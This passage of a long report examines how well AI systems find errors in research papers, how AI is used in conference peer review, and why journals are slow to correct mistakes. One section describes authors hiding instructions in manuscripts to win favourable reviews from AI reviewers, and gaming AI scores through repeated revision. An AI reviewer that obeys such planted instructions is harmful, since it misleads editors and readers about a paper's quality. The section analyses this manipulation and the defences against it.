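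In other ways planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Nguyen and colleagues used one LLM to write their errors and others to look for them, and they warn that LLMs may be especially good at noticing the kind of mistake an LLM would invent. A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of the paper. If someone flips a sign in one equation of a finished paper, the later equations still follow from the original, so a reader can spot the inconsistency. Nguyen and colleagues made such inconsistencies more likely by removing edits to values that the rest of the paper never used, since those looked like typos. But when a researcher gets the sign wrong while writing the paper, the later equations may follow from the mistake and agree with one another.

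The mix of errors also affects the results. Litvak drew evenly on a list of error types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. If omissions are common, 71 per cent is too high. Tests on natural errors include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and SPOT also required the authors to have admitted them. Errors that nobody has noticed yet are presumably harder to find.

The small studies of natural errors disagree. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?*, 2026). ChatGPT Pro sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. By contrast, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*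 (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes running a few dozen published mathematics papers through AI, which flagged a mistake in five of them. All five mistakes were real, but Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many the AI missed in the rest.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected a larger set of 109 errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. Both methods they tested had found about 90 per cent of the mistakes in AI-written solutions to competition problems, but the researchers describe the mathematics papers as harder. Unlike Son and colleagues, they treat the number of flags that matched no known error as an upper limit on false alarms, since some may point to errors that the papers' authors never disclosed. Measuring recall on natural errors properly would require ordinary papers in which experts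 had already found every error, which would take them a very long time.

### Are mathematicians making fewer errors?

The most recent evidence on natural errors comes from MathArena, a project that tests LLMs on mathematics. In October 2026 it published a search for errors in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work without peer review. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by study co-author Tim Gehrunger, describes the search. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples, meaning specific cases in which a theorem fails. Each counterexample was then checked and graded for severity.

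| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear, but the theorem as worded has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with a major error dropped from about 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent, or two papers in the later group. At the old rate, there would have been about eight, and two or fewer would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. So something probably changed, but with so few cases the true rate in the later group could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 per cent.

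Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before they post a paper and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger they do this. The other possibility is that AI wrote parts of the newer papers, and that models have more trouble finding errors in arguments a model produced. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those two months. The literature has improved if authors are checking first, but it may have got worse without anyone noticing if the errors are only harder to see.

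The share of papers with any counterexample is a steadier measure than the number of major errors, of which there were only a handful. It fell from 64 to 39 per cent, a drop of nearly two fifths. If AI had written a quarter of the later papers and GPT-6.1 Sol had missed every error in them, the share would have fallen only to 48 per cent. For AI writing to explain the whole drop, AI must have written many more papers than acknowledge it, and the model must have missed every error in them. Checking by authors explains the drop more easily. It requires about two fifths of the authors whose papers had a problem to have found and fixed it first, and someone who wrote every word of a paper may run a check without thinking it worth mentioning.

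Even so, the drop overstates the improvement. Authors who check their drafts with GPT-6.1 Sol or a similar model remove the errors that such a model can find, so MathArena finds few when it runs the same model on the finished papers, however many errors of other kinds remain. The study also can't rule out a more favorable version of the second explanation, that AI-written arguments now contain fewer errors than human-written ones. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs, or by asking mathematicians to read a sample of the later papers in which the model found nothing.

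### False alarms

Major errors are rare enough that most of even a good checker's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 papers, of which 6 per cent contain a major error, and it flags 70 per cent of the flawed papers and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 42 of the 60 flawed papers and 94 of the 940 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. If authors check their drafts first and the share of flawed papers falls to 1.5 per cent, only about 10 per cent of the same checker's flags are right. A journal therefore gains less from repeating the check when authors have already done it carefully.

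Bianchi and colleagues did much better than this, at 83 per cent, partly because they were looking for mistakes of any size. Their checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of papers. When almost every paper contains a mistake, a flag is usually right, but an editor can't tell from the presence of a flag whether to worry about the paper.

An LLM that gives only a yes or no is even less useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three freely downloadable models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether the articles had "clear errors". One model answered yes for almost every article, and another for over 90 per cent of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended far more on the model than on the journal.

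Some false alarms have simple causes. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined, the software that converted the PDF into text had lost a square root sign, so the checker flagged a correct formula as wrong. In another, the checker flagged the use of the letter Z for a quantity that usually goes by a different letter, even though the paper defined it precisely. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and examined the 283 comments that users disliked. An LLM sorted these by likely reason and classed 39 per cent as false alarms and 17 per cent as trivial. It classed another 22 per cent as correct points that the author had dismissed, so users' votes are an imperfect guide to precision. Users also voted on only 2.5 per cent of the comments they saw.

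A faulty checker can also produce a false finding about a whole literature. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported an automated audit of 50 survey papers about LLMs, in which 17 per cent of the citations appeared untraceable. It attributed most of these to AI models inventing identifiers for real titles. A re-audit traced each flagged citation back to the reference in the survey authors' own files and showed that the result did not hold. The new version of the paper corrects the error.

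### How long a flag takes to confirm

False alarms matter less when someone can dismiss them quickly. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if an AI flags a lemma as failing for *n* = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can check this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

A case from Bianchi and colleagues shows how much a counterexample helps. A theorem in a 2021 paper on neural networks implied that, under certain conditions, the paper's method always gives different networks of points different summaries. The checker flagged a step in the proof, which left open whether the theorem was false or just needed a better proof. A human reviewer settled it with a counterexample that uses two networks, each made of two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first network and 1 and 3 in the second. The method applies a function to each number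 and then pools the old and new numbers. The theorem allows a function that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so both networks end up with the same pool of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their summaries are therefore identical, and the theorem is false. A reader who knows nothing about neural networks can follow this arithmetic.

Other flags take much longer to check. If a flag concerns a possible gap in a proof, someone has to reconstruct the argument and find out whether the gap can be filled. If it concerns a psychologist's data analysis, someone may have to get the data and run the analysis again. When a paper doesn't say whether the authors left out any measures, often only the authors can answer. Even a GRIM flag, which takes a minute to confirm, can lead to weeks of correspondence about where the impossible number came from.

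Checking the 136 flags in the worked example would take about 23 hours at ten minutes each. At two days each, it would take 272 working days, more than a year of one person's time. Most of that time would go on the 94 false alarms. GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many of the comments that matched no planted error were worth reading.

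MathArena looks only for counterexamples, which makes errors easy to confirm but misses flawed proofs of true theorems, since a true theorem has no counterexamples. Castillo-Ramirez gives an example from a 2023 paper written with a former student. ChatGPT flagged an incorrect description of certain mathematical objects in their proof of one theorem, but reported that the theorem still seemed to hold. The co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

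### What a clean report is worth

In the same worked example, 864 of the 1,000 papers are not flagged, and 18 of those contain a major error. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a major error from 6 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is useful, but it depends on a recall figure that nobody has measured well for natural errors.

LLM checkers can find more of the errors in proofs by checking each proof several times. Barkallah and colleagues reject a proof if any run rejects it, though this also causes more false alarms. They also have an LLM rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the modules one by one. This worked better than asking a model to judge the whole proof at once. But an LLM still decides whether each module is right, and it can make the same mistake on all of them.

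Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer can check them. Every symbol in Lean has one exact meaning, and an ordinary program, with no LLM involved, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so when a proof passes, nobody needs to estimate what share of errors the checker catches.

People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. Epoch AI, a research organisation, writes that one can be confident in a proof that passes "so long as the problem statement is formalized correctly". If someone translating a theorem about prime numbers accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, Lean will accept a valid proof that establishes nothing about primes. Comparing the original statement with the Lean version takes far less work than reading a long proof,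 but it requires someone who understands both.

The main obstacle has been the effort of translating proofs into a formal language such as Lean. In May 2026 Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics could take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI, and that Lean's libraries lacked much of what modern research needs. The effort required seems to be falling quickly for proofs that AI produces itself. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate. For the older literature, Castillo-Ramirez thinks that a certificate is usually more than anyone needs and that searching for concrete mistakes is a better use of time.

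Outside mathematics, formal proof often can't settle whether a paper is right. Lean could confirm that a psychologist's formula follows from its assumptions, but it couldn't show that the participants existed, that the questionnaire measured what it was meant to, or that the researchers reported every analysis they ran. To check those things, a journal has to rely on flags for possible errors and on people with time to investigate.

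## AI in peer review before publication

Journals and large computer science conferences ask experts to read papers before publishing them. A journal editor, or a conference's area chair (a senior researcher), collects reports from two or more reviewers. The authors reply or revise, and the editor decides whether to publish the paper. An error that reviewers catch at this stage stays out of the published record, so nobody has to retract the paper over it later.

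Reviewers tell the editor whether a paper is correct and whether it matters enough to publish, and they tell the authors how to improve it. Someone can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A statistician may find every faulty test in a paper on bird migration without knowing whether ornithologists will care about the result. Studies of AI reviewers often measure performance on different jobs, which explains much of the disagreement among their results.

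Human reviewers miss many major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials that measured how many they find. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68 per cent of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

Reviewers also disagree about what to accept. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The organisers sent 10 per cent of submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them. Committees that picked papers at random would have differed on 35 per cent. Since the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of submissions, each committee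 must have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### Twice as many papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number. The conference nearly tripled its committee, to more than 28,000 people, but had to draw on less experienced reviewers to do so. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026).

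Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also doubled, from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026. Jayaram and colleagues think AI explains part of the growth, though they can't prove it.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 in earlier years. A reviewer may need days to check the proofs in one paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers are both allowed to use AI.

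The limit affects only the most prolific authors, and submissions doubled despite it. The video probably helps more, because an author who understands a proof is more likely to notice if it is wrong and can answer a reviewer who asks about a step, though the video can't show that the proof is correct. Making submissions public gives authors another reason to check their work, since colleagues will see a bad paper even if the committee rejects it.

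### A private check for authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reviews a paper before its authors submit it. One AI agent divides the paper into segments and assigns more computing time to the difficult ones. Other agents each review one segment and can refer to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports and searches the web to remove comments that cite nonexistent papers or theorems. PAT found 26 of 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science papers from the SPOT collection, while the same model given a single prompt found 16.

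Google offered an earlier version of PAT to authors at STOC in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. Authors could run it once on their manuscript, and reviewers never saw the report. PAT processed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6 per cent said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Among 733 ICML authors, 35.4 per cent said the same, and 31 per cent had run new experiments because of its comments. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, credited PAT with finding "a subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm in time to fix it.

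Google ran the survey on its own product, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more willing to answer. But even if nobody who skipped the survey had a serious gap in their paper, PAT would have found such gaps in about 270 papers, or 6 per cent of those it checked, before reviewers saw them. This assumes that each answer concerned a different paper.

More than 90 per cent of respondents at both STOC and ICML found the comments mostly or very helpful, though only 55.8 per cent at STOC and 64.8 per cent at ICML thought they were mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate many false alarms because they know their own paper and may need only a minute to dismiss a mistaken objection that would take an outside reviewer an afternoon. They can also fix a real error without admitting it to anyone, which avoids the embarrassment that delays corrections after publication.

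Because the report is private, nobody checks whether authors act on it. Jayaram and colleagues also warn that a weak paper looks stronger once AI has removed its obvious faults, so reviewers have to work harder to see what is wrong with it. A private check lowers the number of new errors per paper without reducing the number of papers.

### An extra report for editors

AAAI went further and gave decision-makers an AI review of each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, contained no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews per paper. They did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its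 own draft. Each review cost less than a dollar, and the full set took less than a day.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on a five-point scale. Respondents rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for making technical errors (by 0.22 points). The AI reviews were useful to 53.9 per cent of respondents and not useful to 20.2 per cent.

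| Committee members' view of the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The first two rows support using AI alongside people. The last row is harder to interpret. The AI may have raised mostly small points that didn't affect the verdict, or busy reviewers may have ignored large ones. AAAI can't tell whether the AI reviews improved its decisions, because every paper received one, leaving no comparison group. Respondents were also volunteers who knew which review came from the AI, and authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did.

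Respondents often complained that the reviews were too long and focused too much on minor points. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, another AI system, was designed to make fewer comments. On a benchmark of 78 papers, it averaged 4.7 comments per paper with a precision of 95.5 per cent, while OpenAIReview averaged 18.6 with a precision of 57.6 per cent. OpenAIReview therefore made nearly 11 good comments and eight bad ones per paper, compared with four or five good ones and almost no bad ones from CMU Paper Reviewer. An author with time to spare may prefer the longer list, but an area chair with many papers to decide on probably won't.

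### Can AI replace the reviewers?

Some reviewers already have AI write their reviews without telling anyone. Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). At the journal *Organization Science*, nearly 40 per cent of reviews contain some AI-generated text, according to the newsletter Scalene.

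Banning AI doesn't stop reviewers from using it. In 2026, ICML randomly assigned reviewers to different rules on AI, and 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers who were not allowed to use it admitted that they had, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍*. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, cites a study that found scores differed by just 0.002 points between the conference's AI policies. So AI use apparently didn't make reviewers harsher or kinder on average, though it could still have changed which papers scored well.

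Two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI reviews are good enough to replace human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found that AI reviewers contradicted one another and missed serious flaws.

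| | King and Worthington | Hamroun |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 124 drafts that authors had not yet submitted to a journal | 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* |
| AI reviewer | Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting | Four models, two of them open-weight |
| Task | Help the author improve the paper | Review the paper and recommend a decision |
| Yardstick | 134 reviews of the same papers by paid experts | The journals' decisions to publish, and one planted flaw per article |
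| Result | Judges strongly preferred the AI reviews | 75.6% of reviews asked for major revision or rejection; models found 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws |

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts. These experts had more time and better incentives than most peer reviewers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the quality of their review high or very high. Claude reviewed every draft twice, once with only the instructions the experts received and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

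The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times, so that no review could win just because it came first. GPT-5.5 never preferred the human review overall. In these comparisons it saw only the reviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when King and Worthington also gave it the manuscripts.

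An AI judge may favor AI prose. To test this, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments. According to 新智元, the reviews' average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, and they still won no comparisons. Claude also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. These controls rule out AI wording and length as explanations, but the judge could still give criticisms the same weight as Claude does.

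Three former journal editors therefore judged ten of the pairs without knowing which review was which, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. GPT-5.5 always chose the AI review, so its 87 per cent agreement with the editors is the same 26 out of 30. That figure isn't further evidence for the AI reviews, although 新智元 emphasises that the editors agreed with one another less often (80 per cent). The editors compared reviews of only ten papers, and Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they couldn't judge the scientific depth of a review without reading the paper closely.

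The comparison of factual errors is more persuasive. King and Worthington had a model check the reviews' claims about a paper against its text. The model counted a claim as wrong only if the paper contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that there were no robustness tests when Section 5 reported some. By this standard, 15.9 per cent of claims were wrong in the reviews by human experts, whom Harvard paid to read the whole paper, compared with 5.5 per cent in Claude's reviews without web search. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly counted a claim of Claude's as an error.

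A recommendation of major revision isn't necessarily wrong just because *Nature* has already published the article, so Hamroun's results may be less bad for AI than they look. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found at least one mistake in almost every published AI paper it read, and most of its flags were correct. A stronger objection is that Hamroun's four models disagreed. One recommended major revision or rejection in 17.5 per cent of cases and another in 100 per cent, so the second model's verdicts couldn't help an editor distinguish between papers.

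The planted flaws are better evidence because Hamroun knew they were there. Even the best model missed about two in five of them. No human reviewers took the same test, but in the earlier trials people found only about a third of major errors. The strongest model Hamroun tested may be better than a typical reviewer and the weakest worse, although the earlier trials used different flaws.

Both results can be true, because a review that GPT-5.5 rates above a human expert's can still miss a serious flaw, especially if the expert missed it too. Claude also had a simpler task, since nobody asked it for a verdict. King and Worthington tested one leading model at its highest setting, whereas Hamroun's range shows how much depends on which model a journal chooses.

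Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two studies. In one, ChatGPT's comments on 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts were less detailed and less varied than those of the human reviewers. In the other, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each comment separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers.

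None of this shows that AI reviews lead to better papers. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their drafts more after reading Claude's comments, and Li found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle. Li also worries about the extra work for authors. Journals usually require a reply to every comment, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 comments on one paper. If most of them are minor, the authors may spend a month on replies without fixing the main problem.

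### Would the same paper get the same score?

An AI that replaces human reviewers also has to score papers consistently, or acceptance will depend partly on chance. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave 56.5 per cent of papers the same score in all ten reviews. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30 per cent.

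Voss is too harsh in arguing that a reviewer has failed if its score for a paper changes by even one point between two readings. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model that departed from its usual score only 5.5 per cent of the time would give ten identical scores for only about 57 per cent of papers. Depending on the model, between 91.5 and 100 per cent of papers in the study had scores that stayed within one point.

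Human reviewers vary much more, though the comparison isn't exact. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculates a reliability of 0.327 for a single human score at ICLR 2025, so differences between papers explain only about a third of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explain the rest. But that figure compares different people, while the Auckland study reran the same model. Comparing human reviewers with different models is fairer, and Hamroun's models differed enormously.

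A consistent reviewer is also of little use if it rates almost every paper highly. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. One of them, Jev, was among the most consistent, changing its rating on a second reading for only 5 per cent of papers. It was also the most lenient, rating 99 per cent of the papers "weak accept" or higher. Two others were nearly as lenient, which is the opposite of what Hamroun found. Whether AI reviewers are harsh or lenient depends on the model and on what people ask it to do.

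### What AI reviewers undervalue

AI seems better at judging whether a paper is right than whether it matters. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had GPT-4o assess papers from two finance meetings in 2024, then looked at which ones appeared in the three top finance journals within two years. The model's verdict predicted publication, but only because of its ratings of correctness and exposition. Its ratings of originality and significance added nothing, and telling it to give more weight to importance didn't help. GPT-4o is an old model, but AAAI's respondents also most often criticized a newer system, in their written comments, for judging novelty and significance poorly.

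Even several AI reviewers together miss many of the weaknesses that human reviewers raise. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight models with the human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. With all eight models' comments pooled, a panel still missed between 33 and 47 per cent of the weaknesses that people had raised. Some of those may not have been real weaknesses, but an editor who relied on the panel would not have heard about them.

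*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when human experts rate them as highly as papers that propose new methods. If this bias holds up, a journal that replaced its reviewers with AI would publish fewer papers that point out errors in earlier work.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), the bioinformatics blogger Stephen Turner accepts that AI may now be as good as people at improving papers, but he wants an accountable editor to decide which papers a field should read. King and Worthington didn't test AI on that decision.

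### Authors who try to sway the AI

Once an AI review can affect a decision, authors have a reason to influence it. Some have put text in their manuscripts meant for AI reviewers, not human readers. Clanuwat (2026) confirmed in *Beyond Imitation* that automated review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation, even though the system studied was good at detecting errors. The headline of a *Science News* report by Ananya (2026) is blunter: *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

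The danger of authors tricking an AI reviewer depends on how a journal or conference uses the AI. Authors gain nothing by tricking an AI that only gives them a private check of their own paper. If they trick one that adds a report to the human reviews, as at AAAI, the human reviewers can still object. But if AI has replaced the human reviewers, the same trick may get a bad paper published.

In 2025, ICML's organisers declared it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with hidden instructions intended to win a favourable review from an LLM. ICLR's 2026 rules make authors fully responsible for everything in their papers and require them to disclose any use of LLMs. The conference can reject a paper without review if its authors don't disclose this use. Such rules deter only authors who think they will be caught, so organisers also have to screen submissions.

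Writing to suit an AI reviewer is harder to ban. For *LLM-REVal*, researchers revised human-written papers that had received low scores from three AI reviewers, and the average score rose by about 0.3 points. Some of the papers may have improved, and part of the rise may be chance, since a paper that gets an unusually low score tends to score higher the second time. But authors who can run the reviewer themselves could keep revising until the score goes up, whether or not the science improves.

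King and Worthington suggest a way to limit this. A journal would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor would then run a second AI review with a secret prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. Authors could still tailor a paper to the public prompt, but they would have to guess what the secret one contains.

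## From a flagged error to a correction in journals and newsrooms

In September 2021, the journal *Scientific Reports* published a paper claiming that an asteroid exploded in the air about 3,600 years ago and destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea. Its authors thought the disaster might have inspired the biblical story of Sodom. In 2022 the same journal published an article pointing out errors in the data analysis, but it did not retract the original paper until April 2025, according to בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*. Critics needed at most about 15 months to find the errors and publish their objections, and the journal then took more than two years to retract the paper. An AI checker that flagged the same errors on the day of publication could have eliminated only the first of these delays.

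### Who pays for a complaint

People who spot errors in published papers usually have to pursue corrections in their own time. Robertson's *Researchers want a better system for fixing bad science* describes how David Allison, a statistician then at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and his colleagues requested corrections to about 25 papers in which they had found errors. They then stopped because "the work took too much of our time".

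Complaining can also be risky. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, reported in May 2026 that a "sleuth", someone who hunts for errors in other scientists' papers, had to defend himself in a Swiss court after being accused of defamation. The court cleared him and awarded him his legal costs. Credit isn't guaranteed either. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), critics of a birdsong study had to fight to be named in *Nature*'s retraction of it.

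The journal normally asks the paper's authors to reply. An author who knows the paper is wrong gains from every month of delay, because the paper still counts towards jobs and grants. In Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* (2023), Retraction Watch founders Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus write that the pressure to publish leads some authors to hire lawyers to fight retractions. Honest authors fear that people will see a correction as an admission of misconduct. Retraction Watch offers a $2,500 prize to scientists who find substantial errors in their own work and take steps to correct them, but that is little compensation for a damaged reputation.

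Even an author who wants to correct a paper may not succeed. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, resigned as president of Stanford University in 2023 after a committee of its trustees found that on at least four occasions he had failed to decisively correct mistakes in his papers. In 2001 he promised a colleague in writing that he would act on one problem, and he didn't. But in 2015 and 2016, after critics posted comments on PubPeer, a site where anyone can discuss published papers, he approached the journals *Cell* and *Science*, although one of his co-authors was uncooperative. *Cell* decided no correction was necessary, and *Science* agreed to publish his corrections but failed to do so.

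Editors and publishers have their own reasons to wait. Oransky and Marcus think publishers fear that admitting errors will hurt their reputation and their income. Many journals hold off until the author's university asks for a retraction, and some then ignore the request for years. The university has little to gain from finding that one of its professors published bad work. Its inquiry can take years, and its lawyers often remove detail from the final report. At Stanford, a case that was already years old moved forward only after reporting by a first-year student.

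These delays mainly harm readers. A doctoral student who spends a year building on a faulty result doesn't know that an editor has received a complaint about it, so she can't press for an answer. The people who know about the complaint all either benefit from the delay or have other work to do.

Some scientists doubt that this matters much. In The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates*, Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies publishing, says that researchers move on from bad studies. He would flag fraud with an editorial note and leave the paper in place. Jennifer Byrne, who studies fraudulent cancer research at the University of Sydney, replies in effect that newcomers can't move on from a study they have no reason to distrust, because "without any flags, all of the literature looks clean". Hanson accepts that warnings help newcomers, so the two differ mostly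 over what a journal should do with the worst papers.

Journals can act faster. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a heart stem cell paper that *The BMJ* retracted months after sleuths pointed out a mismatch in its data.

### The National Academies' timetable

In November 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, a study of how journals handle errors. Randy Schekman, a Nobel Prize-winning cell biologist, chaired the 14-member committee. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* lists a co-founder of PubPeer and Holden Thorp among its committee members. Thorp became editor-in-chief of *Science* in 2019, after the journal had mislaid Tessier-Lavigne's corrections.

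The committee concluded that journals take too long and apply inconsistent standards. It proposed that editors assess a concern within four weeks of learning of it. By week 12, the journal should have published a notice, even an interim one, or be deciding what to do. By week 25, it should have resolved most cases. Some news accounts reported a 12-week limit for the whole review, which is stricter than the National Academies' own description. Existing guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an international body that advises journals, asks only for a prompt response.

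It is hard to say how far journals are from meeting the timetable. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026) reports that retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, but that period includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, so outsiders can't tell slow detection from slow handling. The figure also leaves out papers that should be retracted but haven't been, which makes the process look quicker than it is.

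The committee wants journals to publish the date they learned of a concern. This may be its most useful proposal. Nobody can compel a journal to meet the 25-week target, but if every notice included that date, anyone could work out which journals miss it.

The committee also wants editors to stop waiting for universities. An editor has to decide whether readers can rely on a paper, while a university investigating misconduct has to decide whether somebody did wrong on purpose, which takes longer and requires private evidence. If a figure shows the wrong cells, the journal can tell readers while the university is still investigating why. The journal and the university should share what they find, but neither should wait for the other to decide.

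This separation should also help honest authors. Schekman says one aim was to lower the enormous psychological barrier they face in correcting an innocent mistake. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist and research integrity investigator on the committee, says authors shouldn't associate retraction with the stigma of misconduct. Thorp had already argued for this change of attitude in a 2022 editorial, and the Committee on Publication Ethics makes the same point in its guidelines. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, welcomed the timetable but warned that some of the other recommendations repeat familiar norms that are hard to enforce. Readers will reasonably keep suspecting misconduct as long as most retractions involve it.

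Finally, the committee thinks journals should look for errors themselves, for example by auditing everything they have published or monitoring PubPeer and social media. AI makes such audits affordable, but a journal could then have thousands of concerns to assess within four weeks.

The study itself soon needed correcting. The National Academies had planned to release it on 19 November but paused because some references were wrong. According to בליזובסקי, reporters at *Science* had found citations that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says that the cited works were real but that some authors' first names were incorrect. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody had checked them again. The National Academies rechecked every citation, corrected the mistakes, promised better procedures and training, and published the study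 on 24 November, less than a week after admitting the problem. It helped that the errors were easy to confirm and that one organisation controlled the text.

### A quarter of a million flags

Volunteer sleuths were finding more problems than journals could handle long before LLMs were used to look for them. *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science* (Price, 2025) quotes an estimate in *Nature* that sleuths have found flaws in hundreds of thousands of papers. Software can now produce a list that long in a single study.

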